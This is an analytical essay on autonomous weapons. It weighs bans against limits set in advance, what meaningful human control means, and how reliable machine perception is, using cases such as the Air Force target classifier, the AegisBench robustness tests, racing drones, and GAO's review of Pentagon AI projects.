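Anderson and Waxman expect autonomy to arrive in small steps. The first version of a robot might have a human in the loop, the next a human on the loop, and a later one might ask for permission only when it predicts civilian harm above some level. Governments would struggle to agree on which version a treaty should prohibit. They also expect the states most interested in such weapons to stay out of a treaty or break it. They note that earlier prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded once the weapons proved useful, although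 the ban on poison gas has largely held.

The New Republic's *Armed Robots* also argues that a ban on developing autonomous weapons would prevent anyone from finding out whether they could become more precise than soldiers. It calls banning research before knowing its benefits "especially pernicious". It would prefer that each state review its weapons under existing law from the design stage onwards, publish the standards it applies, and work towards shared norms with other states.

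This approach relies heavily on governments to judge their own weapons, often in secret. Anderson and Waxman accept that the United States could not publish most test results. They propose that it disclose its review procedures and share results with allies. That might build trust among allies, but it would give a rival little reason to believe the reviews were honest.

Gradual change also makes the reviewers' job harder. If the human role shrinks a little with each version, reviewers may approve every small step without asking whether the operator still has any real control. Anderson and Waxman warn that an operator who is supposed to supervise a weapon may have too little time or information to do so, which would make the weapon autonomous in practice. Reviewers following their approach can detect this only if they test what operators can actually do.

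Some opponents would want a ban even if the machines performed well. *Robots and Respect*, an essay on Arkin's exchanges with his critics, concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have claimed, but still finds it strong enough to justify a ban. Anderson and Waxman accept that some dignity may be lost when a machine decides to kill a person, but they think this concern has to give way at some point if the machine kills fewer people. Better test results cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is partly about whether results are all that matters.

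### The human record

Arkin, Anderson and Waxman measure machines against soldiers' actual conduct. A similar argument applies to driverless cars, which could save lives without driving perfectly. This standard is reasonable, since rejecting a machine for its errors helps nobody if the person who replaces it makes more.

Comparisons between machines and soldiers have to involve the same task in the same conditions. A drone that rarely misidentifies tanks in a desert may still be worse than soldiers at identifying gunmen in a town. Software can also point out possible mistakes to a soldier who makes the decision. If the two together do better than either alone, outperforming an unaided soldier is not enough to justify removing the soldier.

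An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers each decide once a day whether to fire, and that each independently gets it wrong 2% of the time. They make about 20 errors a day and rarely more than 30. Suppose instead that 1,000 identical drones make these decisions, with no errors on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day they meet something their software misreads, perhaps a new kind of camouflage, and every drone gets it wrong. The drones average 10 errors a day, half the soldiers' rate, but they make all 1,000 errors on the same day. A 60-day trial would have a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of missing the problem.

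Scharre (2016) examines this kind of accident in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he warns that if weapons of one type share a flaw, many could fail at once and even turn on friendly forces. He lists hacking and manipulation by an enemy among the possible causes. An enemy who discovers the camouflage will use it every day, so the drones' average from peacetime testing will no longer hold.

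Supporters reply that soldiers can share errors too, through bad orders, poor training or prejudice. In the 2006 survey, 17% of the troops agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. They also argue that engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every drone at once, which no army can do with its soldiers, and that commanders can limit the damage beforehand by using several different programs or sending out only a few drones at a time. If the first 10 drones had to report back before the rest could attack, and somebody spotted the mistake, there would be 10 errors instead of 1,000.

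*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American research organisation CNA, also rates the risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from commonly feared scenarios as low, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that people run. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes research on organisations that manage hazardous technology safely, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines, and notes that scholars have proposed them as a model for handling autonomous weapons. These organisations defer to expertise, learn from failures and move authority up or down as the situation requires. Their safety record is encouraging, but the crews who achieved it work closely with their machines and can step in when something looks wrong.

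## The case for limits set in advance rather than approval of each action

A person who presses "approve" may control very little. Suppose an operator receives sixty recommended targets an hour, each with a picture and a score. With only a minute for each target, she can judge it only by its score, so she approves everything above 0.9. The same strikes would take place if software did the approving. The engineers who trained the classifier and whoever chose the 0.9 threshold and the search area made the real decisions earlier. On the third view of who should decide, human control lies mainly in such earlier choices.

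### The tasks left over

Much of the reasoning behind this view comes from industry. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where computers did the routine work and a person had to take over when something went wrong. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

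Automation also takes away the practice an operator needs to take over in an emergency. An experienced operator adjusting a process by hand brings the output smoothly to its new level with a few changes, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when the alarm sounds. The expert also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

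Bainbridge also argued that an operator has "an impossible task" when asked to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides faster and more accurately than people. Nobody can verify those decisions as they happen, so the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. That check relies on the same human judgement that the company did not trust for this work. An officer who has to approve a classifier's targets within seconds is in much the same position.

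Bainbridge wanted to keep operators. She recommended giving them regular practice, by hand or in simulators, and building machines that fail in obvious ways. If a failure could unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have enough time. This supports making human decisions earlier. A commander who plans a mission the evening before can question the engineers, consult a lawyer and change her mind.

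Her paper is a short review of research on industrial plants and cockpits. It explains why supervision can fail, but does not measure how often it fails when people supervise weapons.

### Who takes the blame

An operator with little control can still receive most of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such an operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology by taking the blame.

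One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. A pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

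The French investigators cited training and the design of the aircraft's feedback as well as the crew's errors, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Two of the three had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish accepts that operators make serious mistakes. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the plant's operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. She objects to explanations that cite only their error, because the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator.

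The operator is not always blamed for an accident. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish discusses a few famous accidents and focuses mainly on public perceptions of blame. Her cases show how operators come to be blamed too much, but not how often this happens.

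If a person must approve every strike and a missile hits a school bus, the log will contain the name of the officer who approved the strike, and the inquiry may look no further. Limits set in advance carry a different risk, because dozens of people may have helped set them and each can blame someone else. An army that relies on such limits therefore needs to record who chose each one and on what evidence.

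### Meaningful human control

In 2011 a British Ministry of Defence document stated that it would be "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. In March 2013 a minister assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The British campaign group Article 36 asked what that meant in *Killer Robots* (2013), and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It wanted the people responsible to have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person would have to start each attack by a positive action, and those who planned and launched it would have to answer for the outcome.

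The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly but also became vaguer. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control*, it was a major theme of the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, to which 87 countries sent delegations in May 2014. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observes that many people dropped the words "over individual attacks". Speakers could then mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the term still has no universally accepted definition.

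Article 36 (2016) replied to complaints about vagueness that the word "meaningful" marked a threshold for states to define. It proposed four elements:

- technology that is predictable and reliable, and that its users can understand
- accurate information about the aim, the technology and the place of use
- timely human judgement, with the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability, including for those who produce and maintain the system

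Article 36 says that pressing "fire" because a computer indicates it, without a clear awareness of what is happening, is not control in any substantial sense. But it had also said in 2013 that setting a mission's parameters is not enough by itself. It takes a position between approval of every shot and open-ended delegation. Under its approach, one attack may include several targets, but a person must make a new judgement before the weapon begins another attack. Article 36 fears that armies will stretch the meaning of "attack" until one decision covers a whole operation.

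*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), proposes two necessary conditions for control to be meaningful, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone that hits a launcher in an empty field has tracked its commander's reasons only if it would have held back with children beside the launcher.

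Tracing means that people can follow the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understood the system well enough to answer for it. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If the designers made that check impossible, they may be responsible.

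Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators as well as those of its operator. The conditions do not settle whose reasons are relevant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this and that a system under meaningful human control can serve a bad goal.

### The same munition over the sea and over a town

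A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives onto it. Suppose one model can search for warships or missile launchers, and its software mistakes one in every 1,000 other ships or vehicles for a target.

In the first case, a patrol aircraft has just searched 400 square kilometres of sea and found one enemy warship and two fishing boats. An officer sends the munition there for 30 minutes. The expected number of false matches is 2 × 0.001, or 0.002, so the chance that the munition mistakes a fishing boat for a warship is about 1 in 500.

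In the second case, the officer gives the munition two hours to search four square kilometres of a town for a launcher. If 1,500 vehicles pass beneath it each hour, the expected number of false matches is 3,000 × 0.001, or 3. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, about 95%. If she cuts the time to 10 minutes, the munition passes over 250 vehicles and the chance falls to 22%. The shorter limit prevents most of the likely errors without any change to the software, though 22% is still far too high.

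The town is a hundredth the size of the patch of sea, but much harder to know about. Article 36 also accepts that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a smaller one on land. It holds that a larger area and a longer search always mean less control when two places are equally complex. The sums also understate the likely errors in the town, because software that is wrong about one ship in 1,000 will probably do worse among lorries, awnings and shadows.

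At sea, the officer has reasons to sink the warship and to spare the fishermen, and the munition responds to both. Its tracking is incomplete, because it would not detect a white flag on the warship, but few such surprises are likely in half an hour. In the town, the software may identify a launcher correctly and still fail the tracking condition, because it doesn't check whether a bus has stopped beside the launcher or the crew has surrendered.

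Responsibility for the sea attack is also easy to trace, because the officer knows how the munition performed in tests against ships, has read the patrol report and chose the area and time herself. Suppose instead that she sent the munition over the town and nobody had tested it among parked lorries. If she knew this beforehand, she is responsible in the way the drunk driver is. If the manufacturer hid it from her, the responsibility moves to the manufacturer. If everyone assumed that somebody else had done the tests, perhaps nobody understood what the munition would do. Adding an "approve" button would then record who approved the attack, but it would not give that person the missing understanding.

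### The Red Cross's limits and bans

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has recommended since 2021 that states agree on new rules for autonomous weapons. Its proposed rules would allow some of these weapons but limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. For the attack at sea, the limits might look like this.

| Limit | Setting for the attack at sea | What it guards against |
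|---|---|---|
| Type of target | One class of warship | An attack on a merchant ship |
| Duration | 30 minutes | A ferry that arrives after the patrol aircraft has left |
| Area | The 400 square kilometres that the aircraft searched | A nearby shipping lane that nobody has checked |
| Scale | One munition | Many munitions making the same mistake |

The Red Cross suggests restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. A warship is always military and can be recognised by its shape, whereas a lorry becomes a lawful target only if the enemy is using it for military purposes, which can't be determined from its shape. The Red Cross also suggests using these weapons only where there are no civilians. These limits would supplement human intervention rather than replace it, because the Red Cross also wants people to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time.

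A limit restricts how armed forces may use a weapon, while a ban prohibits the weapon whatever its settings. Limits suit the loitering munition better than a ban because it could be acceptable at sea for half an hour but unacceptable in the town. The Red Cross proposes two bans on weapons that limits cannot make acceptable.

It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Limits work only if someone knows roughly what the weapon will do within them. If a munition could change its own criteria for a target after launch, a 30-minute limit would restrict how long it searched, but the officer still could not say what it was searching for.

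The second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. A person can stop being a lawful target within seconds, for example by surrendering. The Red Cross also has an ethical objection to leaving a person's death to a machine's sensors. The ban depends on what the software is designed to detect, so a munition that searches for tanks could still be legal even though it will kill their crews. Arkin would not accept this ban, because it would also rule out a future machine that identified fighters more accurately than soldiers do.

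The international campaign Stop Killer Robots, which Article 36 helped to found, takes a similar position. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for rules on meaningful human control. It warns that UN talks now focus so heavily on compliance with existing law that they may neglect the broader importance of human control. The Red Cross proposes a separate ban on unpredictable weapons. A requirement for human control can achieve much the same result, since Article 36 wants to prohibit any weapon that does not allow such control and treats predictability as part of it.

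Some lawyers think limits are too weak. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* argues that people should control individual attacks as well as overall operations, and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this. A ban is also easier to state than a limit and harder to get around. A munition with a 30-minute limit looks the same from the outside as one with a 30-hour limit, and a commander who is losing a battle has a strong reason to change the setting. But a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would also rule out the attack at sea, where the danger to civilians was small.

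### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "control" with "command". They borrow from mission command, a practice in which a leader states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that control demands constant supervision, which slows the machine and depends on a radio link that an enemy can attack. Under their proposal, a machine would act within its commander's intent and report back when it could.

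Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the journey time, the robot must notify her with a recommendation. The robot first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The robot sends her a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. She receives the news partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly.

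That outcome is sensible for an ambulance, because waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier, and the commander could still have ordered a different route when she heard. But a loitering munition might find a warship just outside its permitted area while the link is down, and attack because its commander wanted warships sunk. By the time she receives the message, it is too late to stop the attack. A limit can't reliably prevent such attacks if the machine may exceed it whenever doing so seems to serve the mission.

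The proposal also makes tracing harder. A robot cannot explain itself to a court, as a sergeant who exceeds his orders can, so somebody else has to answer for what it did. Hepworth and colleagues hold the military unit as a whole and its established system of command accountable. This reflects how armies work, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one particular person. The commander in the story could reply that she set the limit at 5%.

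Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, which conflicts with autonomy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version conflicts with it much less, because it lets people exercise control through design and testing. Replacing "control" with "command" is therefore unnecessary if the aim is only to let machines work while out of contact. Hepworth and colleagues credit "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, whose version is stricter. It sets out well-defined actions for a range of circumstances, and she modelled it on the instructions patients leave about the treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak.

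Human command of unmanned weapons could work if commanders separated firm limits from flexible ones. A munition might choose its own height and search pattern, and go beyond the planned pattern if the wind changed, but never attack outside its assigned area or after its time limit. If it lost contact, it could still adapt its flight but not make its own decisions about firing. This rule suits most attacks, since holding fire is usually safer. It is less suitable for missile defence, where a ship may be lost if its gun cannot fire without permission.

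### When the limits do not fit

The earlier objection to a ratio fixed in advance, that nobody can foresee every case, also applies to firm limits. Bainbridge criticized operating procedures for the same reason, noting that companies train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to use their own intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. At sea, for example, a storm could push a ferry into the munition's area ten minutes after the patrol aircraft has left.

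Short time limits reduce this risk but do not remove it. Article 36 points out that information goes out of date as people and objects move, and that a commander's aims may change after launch. It therefore wants people to be able to stop a weapon that operates for a long time. A munition that searches for ten hours could be designed to land unless an operator renewed its permission every 30 minutes.

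Armed forces can also combine limits with live approval, and each makes the other work better. In the example of the town, the software flags an average of 1.5 ordinary vehicles an hour. If real launchers bring the total to two, an operator with one munition has about half an hour for each decision and can ask for another camera angle. With ten munitions over ten similar districts, she would face 20 decisions an hour and have three minutes for each. Limiting how many munitions one person supervises therefore gives her more time to consider each approval. She may also notice something the limits did not cover, such as a bus.

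Supervisors can also have too little to do. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour, so the software would need to alert the operator when it found something. The operator would also need regular practice at rejecting bad recommendations.

The combination depends on a working link. If an enemy jams the link over the town, the munition follows the instructions people gave it beforehand, which might be to keep searching, attack the best match or fly home.

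## Whether machine perception holds up in unfamiliar conditions

A commander's threshold for attack, a rule against firing near people and a 30-minute search limit all depend on error rates measured elsewhere, usually in a trial. Cummings argued in 2017 that data-driven algorithms are "inherently brittle" and are not guaranteed to detect a pattern even slightly different from those in their training. If she was right, trial results are a poor guide to how the weapon will perform in a new place.

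### From pixels to a score

The first layer of a classifier multiplies the brightness values in small patches of an image by numbers called weights and adds up the results. The totals are high where there is an edge or texture. Later layers do the same with the totals from earlier ones, so they respond to larger features such as wheels, tubes and outlines. The last layer produces one total for each label on the classifier's list. During training, a program compares the output with labels people have given the images and adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes.

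To turn the totals into scores, a classifier usually raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each total, then divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose the total is 3.0 for "launcher" and 0.8 for "truck". The score for "launcher" is

*e*^3.0 / (*e*^3.0 + *e*^0.8) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.2) = 0.90.

The formula turns any totals into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so these properties do not show that a score is a probability. If strong sunlight sharpened the edges in the picture and doubled both totals, the launcher score would rise to 0.99 without any new evidence of a launcher. If the vehicle were a combine harvester, the software would still have to divide the whole score between "launcher" and "truck". The calculation does not measure how far the image differs from the training images.

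Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. They can check this on labelled images and correct the scores. One common correction divides all the totals by the same number. For example, dividing by 2 would lower the score above from 0.90 to 0.75. The correction is reliable only for images like those used in the check.

Scores from different programs may not be comparable either. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three programs that detect people in aerial photographs, setting each program's cut-off at the score that best balanced missed people against false alarms. On one set of photographs the cut-offs were 0.99, 0.65 and 0.45, yet each program found between 75% and 79% of the people. Two of the programs would count an object with a score of 0.70 as a person, but the third would not.

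### The same detector on two roads

A detector's alerts can become much less reliable in a new place even if it tells vehicles apart just as well there. Suppose it flags 95% of military vehicles and 5% of all others. Near the front, where half the vehicles are military, 95% of the vehicles it flags are military. On a quiet road, where 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 19 of those and 49 others, so only about 28% of the vehicles it flags are military.

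| | Quiet road | Near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 20 | 500 |
| Other vehicles | 980 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 19 | 475 |
| False alerts | 49 | 25 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 28% | 95% |

On the quiet road, the detector raises 68 alerts, and only 19 are correct. It flags a small share of the other vehicles, but there are so many of them that false alerts outnumber correct ones. A commander who treated each alert as 95% certain would be badly wrong, because only 28% are correct. That is far below the 80% she needed to justify an attack when striking a civilian was four times as bad as missing a launcher.

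A manufacturer that tests its tank detector on equal numbers of tanks and lorries can truthfully report that 95% of its alerts are right, but most alerts may be wrong if the buyer uses it where tanks are much rarer than lorries. The buyer needs to know how often the detector misses a tank, how often it mistakes a lorry for one, and roughly how common tanks will be.

For 90% of the alerts on the quiet road to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about two of the 980 other vehicles, an error rate of 0.2% instead of 5%. Adding a second sensor might be easier. If it had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 18 of the 19 correct alerts and only two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 88% of the confirmed alerts would be right. But a second camera would add very little if both cameras mistook a crane lorry for a launcher, because their mistakes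 would not be independent.

### The Air Force's missile detector

The best-known military example of false confidence, from 2021, is an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program described in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

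A missile on its launcher looks like a long tube with wheels beneath it when seen from the side. The wheels are hidden from above, and the tube looks like a narrow rectangle, much like a pipe or a lorry's trailer. A classifier that has learned to recognise the side view still produces a score for an overhead image, even though the image may contain few of the features it learned.

The account is a general's spoken summary, although it is often repeated as if it were a published experiment. It omits the number of images and leaves unclear whether the 25% refers to alerts, missiles or pictures. The remark about confidence could mean that the average score was about 0.90, or that the program gave a confident answer in 90% of cases. The program was experimental, and Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The episode is good evidence that a program could be confidently wrong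 in 2021, but it does not show how often targeting software makes such errors today.

His explanation does point to a lasting problem. A company that builds driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians from any angle. Armed forces may have many overhead pictures of a Russian or Chinese missile, but very few from the height and angle at which a small drone would approach it. Some developers fill the gap with artificial images, which help only if they resemble real ones.

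The effect of viewpoint also appears in civilian research. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey comparing results from ground-level and aerial photographs, reports that one well-known detector lost 50% of its performance on aerial images and another, Faster R-CNN, lost 30%. Both are older designs, and people seen from the air appear smaller as well as at a different angle. Training can recover much of the lost performance. Faster R-CNN, also one of the three detectors in AegisBench, found 75% of the people in one set of clear images there and 88% in the other after training on aerial photographs.

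### Dusk, dust and fog

Vinaykumar and Kamasani then tested the detectors in worse conditions by altering the photographs to imitate smoke, dust, flood water, rain, camera shake and fading light, each at three strengths. One set of photographs showed wilderness from high altitude, and the other showed staged rescues from lower down. They set the cut-offs on clear images and did not adjust them for the altered ones, because a rescue team cannot retune its software in the middle of a search. The table gives the share of people found at the greatest strength, from the worst detector to the best.

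| Condition | Wilderness, high altitude | Staged rescues, lower altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Glare from water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Fading light | 0% | 0% |

The strongest fading left less than a twentieth of the light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to dim dusk rather than darkness. Some of the drop in detection came from the detectors rather than the pictures. With a third of the light left, one detector still found 45% of the people in the wilderness photographs, while another found none of them.

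Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran one detector on 300 real night photographs, where it found 2 of 759 people. This result is harder to interpret because the photographs showed city streets and the detector had been trained on staged rescues. Without a daytime test on the same streets, nobody can tell how much of the failure darkness caused.

Further training on moderately darkened images helped a little. At the strongest fading, which the extra training did not include, the detectors went from finding nobody to finding between 6% and 19% of the people. On the real night photographs, the retrained detector found 4 people instead of 2. In the other conditions, Faster R-CNN improved on average, but another detector got noticeably worse in 17 of the 24.

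The rain results show that a single robustness score can be misleading. Rain made little difference in one set of photographs but almost stopped the detectors from working in the other. The length of the simulated streaks depended on the size of the photograph rather than the size of the people in it, so the streaks may have been too long in the large wilderness images. The two authors, who list a high school as their affiliation, published their code and results so that others can check them. Their main finding does not depend on one detector, since all three failed at the strongest fading in both sets. But the conditions were simulated and applied one at a time, and a real flood at night combines several.

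Simpson's program gave wrong answers with high confidence, whereas these detectors gave no answers in the dark. Their output for a photograph in which they missed everyone was the same as for a photograph of an empty field. Anderson and Waxman suggested a rule that stops a weapon from firing if it detects a human near the target, but at dusk a weapon with one of these detectors would find nobody and fire.

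In the staged rescues, glare also increased Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655, while the model still found 63% of the people. With that many false alarms, an operator would at least notice that something was wrong.

Developers of software that spots hostile drones from the ground have also done much of their testing in good weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that major collections of test videos, even those with night scenes, contain no fog. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) describes a way to fill such gaps with computer-generated video, which shows the same drone on the same flight path in different seasons and weather so that testers can trace a fall in accuracy to the change in conditions.

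Detectors can be made more robust. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up each image before detection. It also cites evidence that combining different kinds of sensor can help in weather absent from the training data. A thermal camera, for example, does not need daylight.

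Each of these programs does one narrow task. The general models discussed earlier might recognise a missile from an angle at which a specialised classifier would fail, but tests of narrow detectors cannot show whether general models would do so. A drone carrying a general model would still depend on its camera, and no model can recover detail that the camera did not record.

Camouflage is harder to test than weather because an enemy can adapt it. A net can hide a launcher's outline, and a sheet of metal can make a lorry look like a launcher. An enemy who captures a drone can try different nets until the software no longer reports the vehicle. AegisBench tests none of this, so good results in its fog and dust would not show that a detector can handle an opponent who is trying to deceive it.

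### What racing drones can do

Racing drones are the best evidence that machine perception can work under severe stress. Swift, the system that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) presented in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, won several races against each of three human champions. It learned partly by trial and error in simulation, and in the races it estimated its speed and position from its own sensors.

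Some victories over human pilots show how well a drone can fly when it is given its position, but do not test its perception. In races held in Zurich in June 2022, another controller beat three champions who had practised on the track for a week. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that a motion-capture system in the arena gave this drone near-perfect position data. The drone also had a shorter delay between sensing and acting than the human pilots.

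The organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed that advantage by banning external positioning. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a set of motion sensors, and the course ran twice through 11 square gates in an indoor hall. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three human world champions in successive knockout rounds and reached about 100 km/h.

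The official results list no finishing time for those three opponents, or for the drone in the final. The drone was still very fast, finishing its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the pilot it beat there took 19.71 seconds in his next race.

The drone also coped with serious sensor faults. Electrical interference corrupted many of its camera images, but it completed the course on one flight with half of them damaged. Its software had a map of the gates, so it could predict where their corners should appear in the next image and discard detected corners that did not fit. Hard turns also pushed the accelerometer past its limit. When a reading differed too much from what a model of the drone predicted, the software used the prediction instead and gave more weight to the camera. Two of four flights crashed without this correction, while all three flights with it succeeded, though this is a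 small sample.

The software could detect unreliable perception to a limited extent because it could compare its readings with gates of known size and shape, which stayed where the map showed them. A drone searching a town for launchers has no map of where they should be or which lorries look like them.

Racing also doesn't test whether software can choose what to aim at. Every gate is legitimate, and the software only has to reach it quickly. This makes racing closer to terminal guidance, where a person has already picked the target, than to searching for one. Bahnam and colleagues note that their software relies heavily on the gates being rectangular, whereas human pilots adapt to other shapes without training. The software also could not detect other drones, and when four drones raced together, their drone caught up with a slower one and flew into it.

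In later experiments in Zurich, reported in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained each controller on one track and tested it on others. The controllers completed none of the unseen tracks; their speed had depended on something close to a memorised route. One crashed after the researchers added a gate, even though the gate lay on the path it already flew. Another turned right at the first gate of a new track because its training track went right, and it crashed.

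Green and colleagues then trained a single controller on many tracks at once, replacing each track when the controller stopped improving on it. The controller completed 69.8% of unseen tracks when it received exact positions and 60.8% when it had to rely mainly on simplified images. An earlier method completed 2.4%. The version with exact positions also completed all four real-world tracks the researchers tested it on. It was about 15% slower than the specialists on the specialists' own training tracks.

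This is evidence against the word "inherently" in Cummings's claim, because similar software was useless on a new track after narrow training but fairly good after varied training. Even with varied training, it failed on about three in ten unseen tracks, and Green and colleagues note that even inexperienced human pilots can usually finish a new course without crashing. They have not yet established how the controller would handle moving gates, new obstacles or very different kinds of track.

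### Ten Pentagon projects

A detector that works in its trial may fail when trees lose their leaves, a maintenance crew fits a new camera or the enemy repaints its lorries, so somebody has to keep checking it once it is in use. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. Those principles encourage monitoring after deployment.

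GAO surveyed ten officials involved in ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations.

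The last answer is the least worrying, since a careful team should find risks. The three who did not know about monitoring are a greater concern, although some projects were at an early stage and may have had incomplete plans. Most of those surveyed had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. GAO did not measure the projects' accuracy, and ten projects cannot represent all 378 AI uses that the Pentagon reported in February 2026.

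The office meant to help these teams was also understaffed. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. A working council on responsible AI, where officials could have shared problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect systems. Even if he is right, monitoring is worthwhile, because an army that fields weapons after shorter trials will discover more of their faults in use.

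Monitoring an armed drone's software is difficult. A factory can inspect a product after its software has approved it, but an army may be unable to inspect a vehicle after a strike because the vehicle is a burnt wreck behind enemy lines. Vehicles that the software missed are even harder to count because nobody has a list of them. An army could have analysts check a random sample of video, including video in which the software found nothing. This would reveal vehicles that the software missed at dusk, provided that the analysts could see more than the software did.

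### Testing whether a system can recognise its limits

Here, a machine recognises its limits if it stops giving answers when they become unreliable. A test therefore has to let it reply "cannot tell" as well as "target" or "not a target". The test should count an image with no detections as "not a target" only if the system also reports that conditions were good enough for it to detect one.

Suppose that three systems each receive 1,000 images taken at dusk.

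| | Images answered | Correct answers | Images marked "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
| System B | 300 | 285 | 700 |
| System C | 300 | 180 | 700 |

System A answers for every image and is right 60% of the time. System B declines most of the images but is right about 95% of the time when it answers, so it has separated the images it can handle from those it cannot. System C declines just as many images but is right on only 60% of those it answers, no better than if it had declined images at random. The test should also include clear daytime images, because a system that always replies "cannot tell" would never make a mistake but would be useless.

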